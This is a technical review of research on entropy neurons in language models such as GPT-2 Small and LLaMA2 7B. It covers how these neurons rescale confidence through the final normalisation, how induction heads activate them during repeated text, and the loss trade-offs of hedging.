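Gurnee and colleagues started from large weights because of weight decay. This adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with the square of the weights, so training shrinks any weight that doesn't reduce the loss enough to justify its cost. Suppose the penalty on an output vector is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ and training has settled. The gradient of the loss must then balance the gradient of the penalty:

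$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L} = -\lambda w.$$

Shrinking the vector by a small fraction $\varepsilon$ would therefore raise the loss by about $\varepsilon\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$. Shrinking a vector twice as long by the same fraction would raise the loss four times as much. Training only approximates this balance, but the argument is still a reason to investigate a long vector that has no visible effect on the logits.

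The norm of a neuron's output vector doesn't indicate what the neuron does, and many neurons with long vectors are uninteresting. A short vector also doesn't imply that a neuron is useless. In Llama-3-8B, Tighidet and colleagues found neurons with a low LogitVar and a high $\rho$ whose output vectors were short compared with others in the layer. They therefore dropped the norm as a criterion and selected neurons by LogitVar and $\rho$ alone.

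A neuron with a short vector $w$ can still have a strong effect, because it adds $nw$ to the residual stream and a large activation $n$ can make up for a small $w$. But some of these neurons may hardly affect the entropy. Tighidet and colleagues ablated them to see whether the model would copy a false statement from its prompt. They did not measure the change in entropy or how much of the effect passed through the normalisation, so their evidence that these are entropy neurons comes from the weights.

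### How models differ

Stolfo and colleagues looked for entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small and Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. Every model had a group of last-layer neurons that wrote mostly to the effective null space, which they defined in the larger models as the bottom 1% of directions. But about 80% of these neurons' total effect on the loss depended on the final normalisation in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, compared with 30 to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. The samples were small, especially for LLaMA2 7B and Gemma 2B, for which they used 30 sequences of 256 tokens each.

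In Pythia and Gemma, most of the effect remains when the divisor is frozen, so the neurons act largely through individual logits. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training settings are the cause, but did not investigate them in detail. The strength of the neurons' output could also matter. When a neuron's contribution is small and perpendicular to the residual stream, halving it halves the direct effect on the logits but cuts the change in the divisor to a quarter. A smaller share of a weaker neuron's effect would therefore pass through the normalisation, even if the neuron pointed in the same direction as a stronger one.

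Tighidet and colleagues selected between 0.7 and 2 of every thousand last-layer neurons in five models. The table gives the approximate counts.

| Model | Directions in effective null space | Last-layer neurons | Selected per thousand | Number selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 40 of 768 | 3,072 | 2 | 6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 48 of 2,048 | 8,192 | 1.1 | 9 |
| Phi-1.5 | 48 of 2,048 | 8,192 | 1.5 | 12 |
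| Mistral-7B | 96 of 4,096 | 14,336 | 1 | 14 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96 of 4,096 | 14,336 | 0.7 | 10 |

Tighidet and colleagues deliberately chose as few neurons as possible, keeping only those with strong characteristics, so a looser threshold would have given higher figures. The largest and newest model in either study, Llama-3-8B, dates from 2024 and is far smaller than the leading models of 2026. These results therefore don't show whether the leading models have entropy neurons.

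### What training contributes

Dropout is the only training setting for which there is some evidence of an effect on how common entropy neurons are. Stolfo and colleagues infer that these neurons are more common in models trained with dropout, because the version of Pythia 160M trained with it has a larger null space. They add that models trained without dropout may also have entropy neurons. Testing the inference would require computing $\rho$ for the last-layer neurons of both versions of Pythia 160M and repeating the ablations with the divisor frozen.

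It is also unclear when entropy neurons form. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) examined five GPT-2 Small models at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps. They counted a neuron as universal if its activations closely matched those of a neuron in another of the models. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% to 5.7% over this period, and in the last two layers more than 90% of universal neurons remained universal from one checkpoint to the next. Gurnee and colleagues list changing the entropy as one role of universal neurons, so entropy neurons may well be part of this stable group. However, Nandan and colleagues did not examine entropy neurons separately, and a quarter of the training was already over by their first checkpoint.

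#### Base models and their post-trained versions

Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant that follows instructions. It often makes models more confident and less well calibrated. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether entropy neurons could be the reason in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. In each model, they took the 25% of last-layer neurons with the largest weight norms and selected the ten of these with the lowest LogitVar. They then compared the base model's ten neurons with those of its post-trained versions. Some of these versions had only been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example responses, while the "Instruct" versions had been through every stage of post-training.

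For the neurons that appeared in both lists, Du and colleagues also compared the ratio $\left|\lVert w\rVert / \log \mathrm{LogitVar}(w)\right|$, which averages 0.088 across all the entropy neurons. The last column of the table gives the average difference as a percentage of that value.

| Base model compared with | Shared neurons (of 10) | Average difference in the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 8 | 0.9% |
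| Llama-3.1-8B SFT | 10 | 0.1% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 9 | 0.03% |
| Mistral-7B SFT | 8 | 0.1% |
| Llama-2-7B Instruct | 9 | 1.9% |

Du and colleagues conclude that they can't attribute the change in confidence to entropy neurons. The overlap is far too large to be chance, so post-training probably doesn't create a new set of entropy neurons with large weights. But they report no comparison with ordinary neurons, whose output weights may have changed just as little. Because they consider only the top 25% of neurons by norm, they could also miss entropy neurons with short output vectors, like those in Llama-3-8B, a close relative of one of their models.

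The larger problem is that neurons with similar output weights can have different effects. A neuron's influence on the divisor also depends on its activation and on the rest of the residual stream, and post-training can change both by altering earlier layers.

Baroni and colleagues trained a control version of GPT-2 Medium further on web text. It kept the same top three entropy neurons, but their effect weakened. Although this was not post-training, it shows that a stable list of entropy neurons is weak evidence that they still regulate confidence to the same degree.

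Du and colleagues may still be right that the cause is something else. A direct test would be to run a base model and its post-trained version on the same text, clip the shared neurons in each, and compare how much the entropy falls.

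## What entropy neurons do when text repeats

An entropy neuron's output weights show how it can affect the divisor, but not when the model uses that effect. Repeated text is the best-studied case in which these neurons activate without a researcher setting their activations by hand.

### A passage that occurs twice

Stolfo and colleagues built 200-token inputs, each made of 100 tokens of web text from C4 repeated once. They ran GPT-2 Small on these inputs and recorded the loss, the entropy and the activations of six entropy neurons at each position. The number of inputs is 100 in the main text of their paper and 500 in the appendix, but the effects are large enough that this discrepancy matters little.

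In the second copy, where the model can rely on induction, loss and entropy fell sharply. Four of the six entropy neurons (11.584, 11.2378, 11.2123 and 11.2910) also became much more active. The average activation of 11.2378 reached about 9, more than twice its level in the first copy. The entropy neurons changed more than almost any others in the last layer.

Entropy fell as the four neurons became more active, but these curves alone don't show whether the neurons caused the drop. To find out, Stolfo and colleagues applied clipped mean ablation during the second copy, using each neuron's average activity from the first copy. This removes only the extra activity that comes with the repetition.

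GPT-2 Small is very confident when it predicts repeated text, and neuron 11.2378 reduces that confidence. Clipping the neuron lowered the entropy in the second copy of the text by up to a further 70%. The neuron had therefore been raising the entropy while the rest of the model lowered it by more.

The 70% is a peak, and it is a percentage of an entropy that was already low. The same change in the divisor changes the entropy by a larger percentage when the distribution is more confident. With only two possible tokens, shrinking the divisor by 10% lowers the entropy by about 7% if the top token starts with a probability of 0.80, and by about 29% if it starts with 0.98. A 70% fall in entropy would require the divisor to shrink by 58% in the first case but only 28% in the second.

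This is one reason the figure is so much larger than the 3% fall that Baroni and colleagues measured when they ablated three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium. Their result is an average for a different model, and they were not testing repeated text in particular. The gap is still what one would expect if these neurons have most of their effect in particular contexts.

#### Neurons that work in the opposite direction

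Neurons 11.584 and 11.2123 also become more active when text repeats, but the extra activity makes the model a little more confident, since clipping either one slightly raised the entropy. Stolfo and colleagues write in summarising their case study that entropy neurons increase entropy during repetition, which is true of the strongest neuron but not of the whole group.

Stolfo and colleagues don't explain the difference, but cancellation in the effective null space could produce it. During repetition, neuron 11.2378 adds a long vector there, and another neuron that writes in a roughly opposite direction would cancel some of it. The researchers clipped the neurons one at a time, so 11.2378 was still fully active when they clipped 11.584 and 11.2123. If cancellation is the explanation, clipping either of these two should have a different effect once 11.2378 has also been clipped.

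The experiment can't show whether the lower confidence is useful. In the second copy, the token that came next in the first copy is always correct, so lowering confidence in case copying fails can only raise the loss. A benefit could appear only on tokens where the model is confident and wrong.

### Short repeats in ordinary text

Web pages rarely contain the same 100 tokens twice in a row, so Stolfo and colleagues repeated the test on natural examples. They selected 1,000 sequences from C4 in which a six-token phrase occurs twice. To exclude trivial cases, they required each phrase to be unique and to contain no repeated tokens. In these sequences, the token after the second occurrence can differ from the token after the first, so copying the earlier token can give a wrong prediction.

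They again clipped each neuron to its average activation on random text. The neurons' activations rose less than in the duplicated passages, and clipping had smaller effects on entropy. Neuron 11.2378 still had the largest effect, and clipping it lowered the entropy by up to 20%. The weaker effect is unsurprising, since this neuron's activation grows over the course of a repetition and six tokens allow little growth. The effect was in the same direction as before, so the first result is unlikely to be an artefact of pasting text together.

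Only one other neuron, 11.2870, raised the entropy in these short repeats. It fires strongly on the first few repeated tokens and then becomes less active. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that it increases uncertainty at the start of a repetition, when the model has little evidence that the text will keep repeating. In their "Mr. Smith" example, only one token has recurred when the second "Mr." appears, and the next name could easily be different. After five or six matching tokens, a coincidence is much less likely.

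The name is only an illustration, but the measured timing of the neuron's activity and its measured effect on entropy both fit the explanation. The neuron also raised entropy in the 100-token repeats, although its average activation there was only on a scale of about 0 to 1, compared with 0 to 10 for 11.2378.

The table summarises how all six neurons behave. The third column shows which of them Stolfo and colleagues label in their plot of activation changes for short repeats. They label neurons whose activation changed a great deal and that write mostly to the effective null space.

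| Neuron | Activation during a 100-token repeat | Labelled for six-token repeats | Effect of clipping on entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2378 | Rises strongly | Yes | Falls by up to 70% in long repeats, up to 20% in short ones |
| 11.2870 | High for the first few tokens, then lower | Yes | Falls in both |
| 11.584 | Rises | Yes | Rises slightly in long repeats |
| 11.2123 | Rises | No | Rises slightly in long repeats |
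| 11.2910 | Rises | No | No marked effect described |
| 11.1611 | No substantial change on average | Yes | No marked effect described |

#### Why long and short repeats pick out different neurons

The two experiments highlight overlapping but different sets of neurons, mainly because they average over repeats of different lengths. If a neuron's activation were 1 above normal for the first six repeated tokens and normal after that, its average change would be 1 over a six-token repeat but only 0.06 over a 100-token repeat, where it would hardly be visible. A neuron whose activation climbs slowly has a small average change over six tokens and a large one over 100. Neuron 11.2870 is close to the first type, while 11.2378 climbs but is strong enough to appear in both experiments.

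An experiment that used only long duplicated passages could therefore miss neurons that matter at the start of a repetition. That would be a serious gap because most repetitions in ordinary text are short, such as names, titles or stock phrases.

The same pattern appears in LLaMA2 7B, a model more than 50 times larger. Its entropy neurons were among the last-layer neurons whose activations changed most in both long and short repeats. The strongest entropy neuron, 31.3228, is the only one labelled in both cases. The others are 31.7648, 31.2164 and 31.3717 for long repeats, and 31.2725, 31.482 and 31.381 for short ones.

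For LLaMA2 7B, however, Stolfo and colleagues report only how activations change during repetition, not how clipping a neuron then affects entropy. They clipped neuron 31.3228 in a separate analysis that was not about repetition, and entropy fell. This neuron probably raises entropy in repeated text too, but two neurons in GPT-2 Small show why a rise in activation is not enough to establish this.

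### Another account of neuron 2123

Two papers from 2026 describe one of the six neurons, N2123, quite differently. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) analyses the last MLP of GPT-2 Small as a kind of routing program. Seven "consensus" neurons are active on most tokens, and when they are inactive, a group of 20 other neurons, the "exception handler", takes over. According to Balogh, N2123 indicates which of the two paths is in use but does not control it, so removing the neuron would not change the path.

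N2123 is almost certainly the same neuron as 11.2123. Both names refer to index 2123 in the last layer of the same model, and the two studies appear to number neurons the same way. Balogh doesn't cite Stolfo and colleagues, yet five of their six entropy neurons (all except 11.2870) are among the 20 in the exception handler. If the numbering didn't match, chance would produce an overlap of only about 0.04 neurons on average.

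#### When the neuron fires

In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, the earlier of the two papers, Balogh (2026) measured N2123's activity on about 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The neuron fired on 94.7% of tokens when all seven consensus neurons were inactive, and on 0.5% when all seven were active. The next token was much easier to predict when all seven were inactive, with a perplexity (the exponential of the model's average loss) of 5.4, compared with 39.5 when all seven were active.

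This fits well with the repetition experiment, since the next token is also easy to predict in a repeated passage. The neuron might respond to predictable continuations in general, including those produced by repetition. Neither author tested this directly.

*Darkness Visible* interprets the neuron in nearly the opposite way, as detecting tokens where the model "doesn't yet know what's happening". As evidence, Balogh reports that the model's top prediction just before the last MLP has an average probability of 0.057 when all the consensus neurons are inactive, and 0.249 when all are active.

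The two papers count neurons as active in different ways, which may explain the conflict. The earlier one requires an activation above 0.1, while the later one also counts activations below −0.1. As a result, the consensus neurons were all silent on 2.3% of tokens in the first paper but on only 0.1% in the second, and these are probably different kinds of token. The firing rate of N2123 is also uncertain, because both papers report 11.3% but the first uses a threshold of 0.1 and the second uses 1.0. The perplexity figures cover far more tokens on which the consensus neurons are silent (11,351, compared with 206), so they are better evidence of when N2123 fires.

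#### Whether the neuron has an effect

Balogh calls N2123 "diagnostic, not causal" because setting it to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, regardless of the consensus neurons' activity. Forcing N2123 on when all the consensus neurons were active had no measurable effect either. Stolfo and colleagues, however, found that clipping the neuron raised entropy slightly in repeated text.

These results are compatible. A 0.1% change in perplexity is a change of 0.001 nats in the average loss, and a small change in temperature barely affects that loss if the model is well calibrated. Balogh's test also used ordinary Wikipedia text, where this neuron may have less effect than in a passage of 100 repeated tokens. The evidence shows that N2123 has almost no effect on average performance, but the neuron could still change the model's confidence, since Balogh did not measure how zeroing it affects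 entropy.

The effective null space may also explain a result that Balogh finds paradoxical. Five neurons form the "Core" of the exception handler: N2123, N2910, N1611, N740 and N2044. Together they account for 54% of the length of the MLP's output when N2123 fires strongly, but zeroing all five raises perplexity by only 0.2%. Balogh proposes that they add a fixed offset that the residual stream overrides. But the first three are entropy neurons, so much of that 54% may do little except change the divisor.

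An entropy neuron adds very little to any logit, so one should be cautious about Balogh's description of the Core as pushing the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "and".

Balogh's data on ordinary Wikipedia text also add to the account of Stolfo and colleagues. Neuron 11.2378 is active on only 5.7% of tokens, but on at least 35% of those where N2123 fires strongly. It tends to fire with 11.584, and Balogh treats the two as a pair that suppresses wrong candidates. In repeated text, however, clipping one has the opposite effect on entropy from clipping the other. One neuron could be raising the model's confidence while the other lowers it, which would be hard to detect from only the tokens each neuron promotes or suppresses.

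It is unclear whether larger models have a counterpart to N2123. In the earlier paper, Balogh found no clean equivalent in GPT-2 Medium or Large, but the search reused neuron indices from GPT-2 Small, which refer to unrelated neurons in other models. In GPT-2 Medium, Balogh examined layer 11, in the middle of its 24 layers, and so would have missed a similar neuron in the last layer.

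## How induction heads switch entropy neurons on

When text repeats, induction heads in the middle layers of GPT-2 Small and several entropy neurons in its last layer become active. Stolfo and colleagues disabled the heads and found that they cause the neurons' activity, though indirectly for most of the neurons. The clipping experiments separately showed that the activity of neuron 11.2378 then raises entropy. What happens in the layers between the heads and the neurons is still partly a guess.

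### Forcing a head to attend to the first token

In symbols, the mixture that an attention head adds to the residual stream at position $t$ is

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\, g_j, \qquad \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j} = 1,$$

where $\alpha_{t,j}$ is the attention weight on position $j$ and $g_j$ is the vector the head copies from there. The weights always add up to 1, so a head that finds no match must still attend to something. Many heads then attend to the first token, which adds very little to the residual stream. In a medium-sized GPT-2 that Gurnee and colleagues examined, the vector that the median head copies from the first token was 19.4 times shorter than its average for other tokens.

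Stolfo and colleagues silenced a head by setting $\alpha_{t,1}$ to 1 at every position, so that it always adds the same vector $g_1$ and in effect behaves as if nothing had repeated. This disrupts the model less than zeroing the head would, because the later layers often receive a similar output from the head in ordinary text.

L5H1 (head 1 in layer 5, counting from zero), L5H5 and L6H9 were the three heads that scored highest on the standard induction test with repeated random tokens. Silencing L5H1 cut the average activation of neuron 11.2378 in the second copy from about 9 to about 4. Silencing L5H5 or L6H9 alone made little difference, but silencing them together with L5H1 lowered the activation further, to near its level in the first copy. Almost all of the neuron's extra activity during repetition therefore depends on these three heads, and most of it on L5H1.

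As a control, Stolfo and colleagues randomly chose six other heads in layers 5 and 6 and silenced them one, two or three at a time. Like the induction heads, these heads placed more than 60% of their attention on the first token on average. But they scored below 0.1 on the induction test, under the 0.3 threshold that *What Survives the Reset* (2026) uses to identify induction heads. Silencing the control heads had little effect on the neurons.

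The control is weaker than it seems because a control head probably still attends mostly to the first token during the repeat. Forcing it to attend only to that token therefore changes its output only slightly. The same intervention changes an induction head's output much more, because that head is attending elsewhere. A stricter control would use heads that are active in the second copy for some other reason.

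#### Why L5H1 matters most

L5H1 needs more matching text than L5H5 to respond strongly. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) compared the two heads on random tokens, varying how many consecutive tokens matched an earlier sequence. When only one token matched, L5H1 placed less than 0.3 of its attention on the token that induction would predict, while L5H5 placed about 0.7 there. With two or more matching tokens, L5H1 placed more than 0.7 there.

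They also found natural repeats in which at least two tokens matched, and replaced one so that only the most recent token still matched. L5H1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's was still 0.43.

Two matching tokens in a row are much better evidence of a repeat than one. This may be why the entropy neurons depend more on L5H1, although neither group of researchers tested that explanation.

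Silencing L5H1 also substantially lowered the activation of 11.584, 11.2123 and 11.2910. Two of these, 11.584 and 11.2123, slightly lower the entropy in repeated text, so the same head switches on neurons with opposite effects on confidence. L5H1 has a more complicated effect on 11.2870. Of the six neurons, only 11.1611 is not clearly affected.

### A general signal that text is repeating

An induction head's output contains information about the particular token it copies, such as "mat". It may also contain something that is the same whenever text repeats. To separate the two, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over the second copy, $\bar{o}$. The original output is the sum of this average and a remainder that varies from token to token:

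$$o_t = \bar{o} + (o_t - \bar{o}).$$

Replacing the output with $\bar{o}$ removes only the remainder, whereas forcing the head to attend to the first token removes both terms.

When Stolfo and colleagues replaced the output of L5H1 with its average, the activation of neuron 11.2378 fell only from about 9 to about 8. Silencing the head had lowered it to about 4, so the average output preserves roughly four fifths of the head's effect. They concluded that much of the neuron's activation comes from a general signal that induction has occurred, rather than from information about a specific token.

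Research on a different task also suggests that the attention layers containing these heads pass on general information. In this task, a sentence introduces John and Mary and then mentions John again as he gives something away, and GPT-2 Small has to predict "Mary" as the recipient. Induction heads help by marking the second "John" as a repeat. Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from prompts that had different names and extra filler text. The model kept 93% of its preference for the correct name, measured against a baseline of zeroing these outputs.

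It kept only about 43% when the replacement came from a prompt that differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and". The signal in this task therefore doesn't depend on the name, but it is more specific than "this token has occurred before". Kissane and colleagues found that it encodes whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and". The average output of L5H1 might also contain more than a repetition signal.

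Stolfo and colleagues also substituted the same average output in the first copy, where the passage has not yet repeated. The neurons' activation barely changed, though it should have risen if the signal were enough to switch them on. So although most of the extra activity in the second copy depends on the signal, something else must be present too.

### Which components act on the neurons directly

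A head in layer 5 or 6 can affect a last-layer neuron directly, because the neuron reads from the residual stream to which the head has added its output. It can also act indirectly, by changing what later heads and MLP blocks add. Stolfo and colleagues measured the direct part for every earlier component. If $w_{\text{in}}$ is the neuron's row of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $s$ is the divisor of the LayerNorm before the last MLP, component $k$ contributes

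$$c_k = \frac{w_{\text{in}} \cdot o_k}{s}$$

to the neuron's input, where $o_k$ is the component's output (with centring and the learned scale absorbed into $w_{\text{in}}$).

Some components contribute a great deal whether or not the text repeats. To isolate the effect of repetition, Stolfo and colleagues replaced the first 100 tokens of each input with a different passage from C4, so that the last 100 tokens stayed the same but no longer repeated earlier text. They then compared each component's contribution over the last 100 tokens in the two versions.

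For five of the six neurons, the induction heads' direct effect was not especially strong and often opposed the neuron's change in activation during repetition. In neurons whose activation rises during repetition, the heads' direct contribution is often negative and becomes more negative when text repeats. Yet silencing the heads lowers these neurons' activation, so the heads' indirect effect must be positive and larger than their direct effect. For example, if a head contributes −1 directly and silencing it lowers the neuron's input by 4, its indirect effect must be about +5.

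The strongest direct contributions came from the MLP blocks in layers 8 to 10 and from L11H8, a head in the last layer. (In each layer of GPT-2, attention comes before the MLP, so L11H8 can affect last-layer neurons.) These components may convert the induction heads' signal into one that activates the entropy neurons.

Stolfo and colleagues inferred that L11H8 and three MLP blocks carry the signal from L5H1 to neuron 11.2378, based on the size of each component's contribution. They did not disable these components, which could be responding to the repetition independently of L5H1. One could test the inference by silencing L5H1 while holding L11H8 and the MLP blocks at their original outputs. If these components carry the signal, the neuron should stay active.

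An attention head among the intermediaries might also explain why the activation of 11.2378 climbs gradually. L5H1 needs only two matching tokens, so it could be strongly active from the second token of the repeat. L11H8 can combine information from many positions, and its output might grow as more of them contain signs of repetition. The direct-contribution analysis doesn't identify what L11H8 attends to, so this explanation is only a possibility.

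#### Neuron 11.2870

The exception is neuron 11.2870, which fires strongly at the start of a repeat and then becomes less active. The induction heads do make a strong direct contribution to this neuron. Silencing head L5H1 lowers the neuron's activation on the first few repeated tokens but raises it on the rest, so L5H1 normally activates the neuron early in the repeat and suppresses it later.

Stolfo and colleagues believe this is possible because L5H1 specialises in longer matches. A head that responds to match length could suppress the neuron once the match is long, which would confine the extra uncertainty to the start of the repeat.

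The explanation is incomplete, because L5H1's behaviour changes most when the number of matching tokens goes from one to two, which happens on the second repeated token, when 11.2870 is still strongly active. The head's attention to the predicted token keeps rising with longer matches, but a stronger version of the same output would strengthen its direct effect without reversing it. The direct effect can change sign only if the direction of L5H1's output changes during the repeat. Otherwise, some other component must reverse the head's influence.

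### Does activation require two signals?

Stolfo and colleagues suggest that the signal missing from the first copy comes from duplicate-token heads. These attend from a token to an earlier occurrence of the same token, whereas induction heads attend to the token after that earlier occurrence. In the second "the cat sat on the", for example, a duplicate-token head at "cat" would attend to the first "cat", and an induction head would attend to the first "sat". *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) lists L0H1, L0H10 and L3H0 as duplicate-token heads in GPT-2 Small.

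According to this conjecture, later heads or MLPs perform an AND operation, producing a trigger for the entropy neurons only when both signals are present. A single MLP neuron could do this. Suppose the signals $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, and the neuron computes

$$\max(0,\; a + b - 1).$$

Its output is 1 if both signals are present and 0 otherwise. The table compares the conjecture with the results for neuron 11.2378, assuming the second signal is present throughout the second copy and largely absent from the first.

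| Condition | Induction signal | Second signal | Observed activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copy, model unchanged | Absent | Absent | Less than half the level in the second copy |
| First copy, average induction output substituted | Present | Absent | Little change |
| Second copy, all three induction heads silenced | Absent | Present | Close to the first-copy level |
| Second copy, model unchanged | Present | Present | About 9 |

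If the two signals added up, substituting L5H1's average output in the first copy should have raised the activation. The results fit better with the neurons needing both signals, but they don't show where the second signal comes from. It might come from induction heads outside the top three, which would also become active only when text repeats. Or the neurons might require the model to be confident about some particular token. In the second copy, the remaining induction heads can still promote the copied token when L5H1's output is replaced with an average, but in the first copy there is nothing to copy.

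The assumption about the first copy is also too simple, because a hundred tokens of English contain many recurring words, so duplicate-token heads should already be active at some positions. If the conjecture is right, substituting the average induction output should raise the neuron's activation at those positions. Averaging over the whole passage could hide this effect.

Disabling the duplicate-token heads in the second copy would not isolate their own effect on neuron 11.2378, because they also influence what the induction heads attend to. A researcher could avoid this problem by first fixing the induction heads' output at its average for repeated text. If the conjecture is right, disabling the duplicate-token heads should then lower the neuron's activation. In the first copy, substituting the average outputs of both kinds of head should activate the neuron, while substituting either alone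 should not.

No later study appears to have run such a test. Tighidet and colleagues motivated their work on copying with the link between induction heads and entropy neurons, but described the link as a preliminary finding. Kuleshova and colleagues found evidence of the link in larger models answering questions from documents, but did not test whether duplicate-token heads are also involved.

The closest later work, *Repetition Neurons* (2024), compares where repetition neurons, induction heads and "self-finding" heads occur in Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. Self-finding heads appear to be similar to duplicate-token heads. In Gemma-2B, the repetition neurons were concentrated in two of the same places as the induction heads, and the self-finding heads shared one of these. In the other two models, the repetition neurons and induction heads did not align strongly.

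This is weak evidence for or against an AND operation, because the repetition neurons are not specifically entropy neurons and components in the same layer don't necessarily interact. A head can also influence a neuron many layers later, as L5H1 does in GPT-2 Small, so a lack of alignment between layers isn't evidence against the conjecture.

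## What hedging costs on correct predictions and saves on wrong ones

Neuron 11.2378 makes GPT-2 Small less confident when text repeats. Whether this helps depends on how often the model's confident predictions are wrong and how much each error adds to the loss. The formula for the loss gives both the increase from hedging on correct predictions and the decrease from hedging on wrong ones.

### When smaller logits lower the loss

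Multiply every logit by a positive factor $b$. An entropy neuron that enlarges the final divisor has roughly the effect of a $b$ below 1. If token $c$ comes next, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(b) = -b z_c + \ln \sum_j e^{b z_j},$$

and its slope is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{db} = \sum_j p_j z_j - z_c .$$

The sum is the average logit, weighted by the probabilities $p_j$ that the model assigns after scaling. As with a small change in the divisor, shrinking the logits lowers the loss if the true token's logit is below this average and raises it if the logit is above.

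Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, express the slope in terms of the loss and the entropy $H$. For a single token, their result becomes

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{db} = \frac{\mathcal{L} - H}{b}.$$

Slightly flattening the distribution therefore lowers a token's loss exactly when that loss is greater than the distribution's entropy. In the earlier example with logits 4, 2 and 0, the entropy was 0.44, so slight flattening raises the loss from 0.14 if "mat" follows and lowers it from 2.14 if "floor" follows.

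Flattening the distribution can't lower the loss on a correct top prediction, because the top token's logit is never below the probability-weighted average of the logits. But flattening can also raise the loss on an incorrect prediction. Suppose the model spreads its probability over hundreds of tokens, with an entropy of 5 nats, and gives 6% to its top token and 5% to the token that actually follows. The loss is 3.0 nats, which is below the entropy, so flattening raises it. The reductions in loss come from errors that the model made confidently.

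Over many tokens, the best single value of $b$ makes the average slope zero, so the average logit of the true tokens equals the average weighted logit. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) derives temperature scaling by showing that, among all the distributions that satisfy this condition, the rescaled one has the highest entropy. Mattei and Loureiro use an equivalent condition, that the average loss equals the average entropy. A model whose average loss exceeds its average entropy is overconfident on average, and a smaller $b$ would lower its average loss.

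Mattei and Loureiro also show that the average loss is a convex function of $b$, so it has at most one minimum unless the logits are all tied. A minimum exists if at least one top prediction in the data is wrong. If every top prediction is right, as is nearly true for a passage that repeats exactly, raising $b$ always lowers the loss, so there is no finite best value.

### A break-even error rate

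Suppose only two tokens are possible and the model gives one of them a probability of 0.99. The difference between their logits is $\ln 99$, or about 4.60. Halving this difference lowers the favoured token's probability to about 0.91.

When the favoured token is right, its loss rises from 0.010 to 0.096, a cost of 0.086 nats. When it is wrong, the loss falls from 4.61 to 2.39, a saving of 2.21 nats. One error therefore pays for the hedge on about 26 correct predictions, and the break-even error rate is

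$$\frac{0.086}{0.086 + 2.21} \approx 3.7\%.$$

| How often the favoured token is wrong | Average loss at 0.99 | Average loss at 0.91 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.056 | 0.119 | +0.063 |
| 3.7% | 0.181 | 0.181 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.240 | 0.211 | −0.029 |
| 10% | 0.470 | 0.326 | −0.144 |

How much a model should hedge depends on how overconfident it is. A probability of 0.99 is well calibrated if the favoured token is wrong 1% of the time. If the token is wrong between 1% and 3.7% of the time, the model is overconfident, but halving the logit gap overcorrects and raises the average loss. Shrinking the gap by a tenth lowers the probability only to 0.984, which reduces the average loss once the error rate is above about 1.3%.

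### What happens to accuracy

Hedging by purely rescaling the logits doesn't make a model less accurate if "accurate" means that the top-ranked token is correct, because rescaling keeps the tokens in order. Greedy decoding, which always picks the top token, would produce the same text. Mattei and Loureiro prove that rescaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits with this guarantee, apart from adding the same amount to every logit. Entropy neurons only approximate a pure rescaling, and Tighidet and colleagues found that ablating them changes some answers.

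Accuracy can also mean the probability the model gives the correct token, which the loss measures. In this sense, hedging slightly lowers accuracy on every correct top prediction and raises it on most confident errors.

Models often choose the next token at random, weighted by probability. In the two-token case, when the favoured token is correct, hedging lowers the chance of drawing it from 99% to 91%. If the model has to reproduce ten such tokens in a row, its chance of getting them all right drops from 90% to 38%.

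Sampling can become less accurate even when the average loss improves. At a 5% error rate, halving the logit gap lowers the average loss by 0.029 nats, but the chance of sampling the correct token falls from 94% to 87%. The loss depends on the logarithm of the probability, so raising the true token's probability from 0.01 to 0.09 lowers the loss a great deal, although the model would still rarely sample that token.

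Training therefore rewards a degree of caution that can be unhelpful when a model writes text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* finds a related conflict in base models with up to about 70 billion parameters. Their entropy on text they generated was higher than their loss on human text, and the gap grew as the generated text got longer. The usual remedies, lowering the temperature or excluding unlikely tokens, improve the text but increase the loss on human writing.

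### The effect on individual tokens

Stolfo and colleagues measured the trade-off for neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small. They compared each token's loss with the neuron clipped to its loss with the neuron intact. They also recorded how highly the model had ranked the correct token.

The neuron slightly raises the loss on correct predictions, where it is already low, and prevents it from rising much higher when the model is confident and wrong. In one example from C4, the model confidently predicts "otherapy" after the token "Mes", which would complete "Mesotherapy", but a different token follows. The neuron is active at this point, and the loss is smaller than it would be without it.

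The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B, 31.3228, has the same effect. Clipping it lowered the entropy substantially, raised the loss on incorrect predictions and lowered it on correct ones. The trade-off therefore also occurs in a larger model with a different version of the final normalisation from GPT-2's.

However, this pattern follows almost mathematically from raising the temperature. Undoing a small increase in the divisor changes a token's loss in proportion to $\mathcal{L} - H$, so the loss must rise on tokens where it was high relative to the entropy and fall where it was low. A neuron that enlarged the divisor at random tokens would produce a similar plot. The experiment shows that neuron 11.2378 is active enough in ordinary text for its effect on the loss to matter, but it doesn't show that the neuron activates where hedging is useful.

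The effect on average loss also depends on how many tokens gain and how many lose. In the two-token example, hedging lowers the loss on each error by 26 times as much as it raises the loss on each correct prediction, but it still increases the average loss if the model is wrong only 1% of the time. A plot showing large decreases in loss on a few tokens can therefore make hedging look successful even when small increases on thousands of other tokens add up to more.

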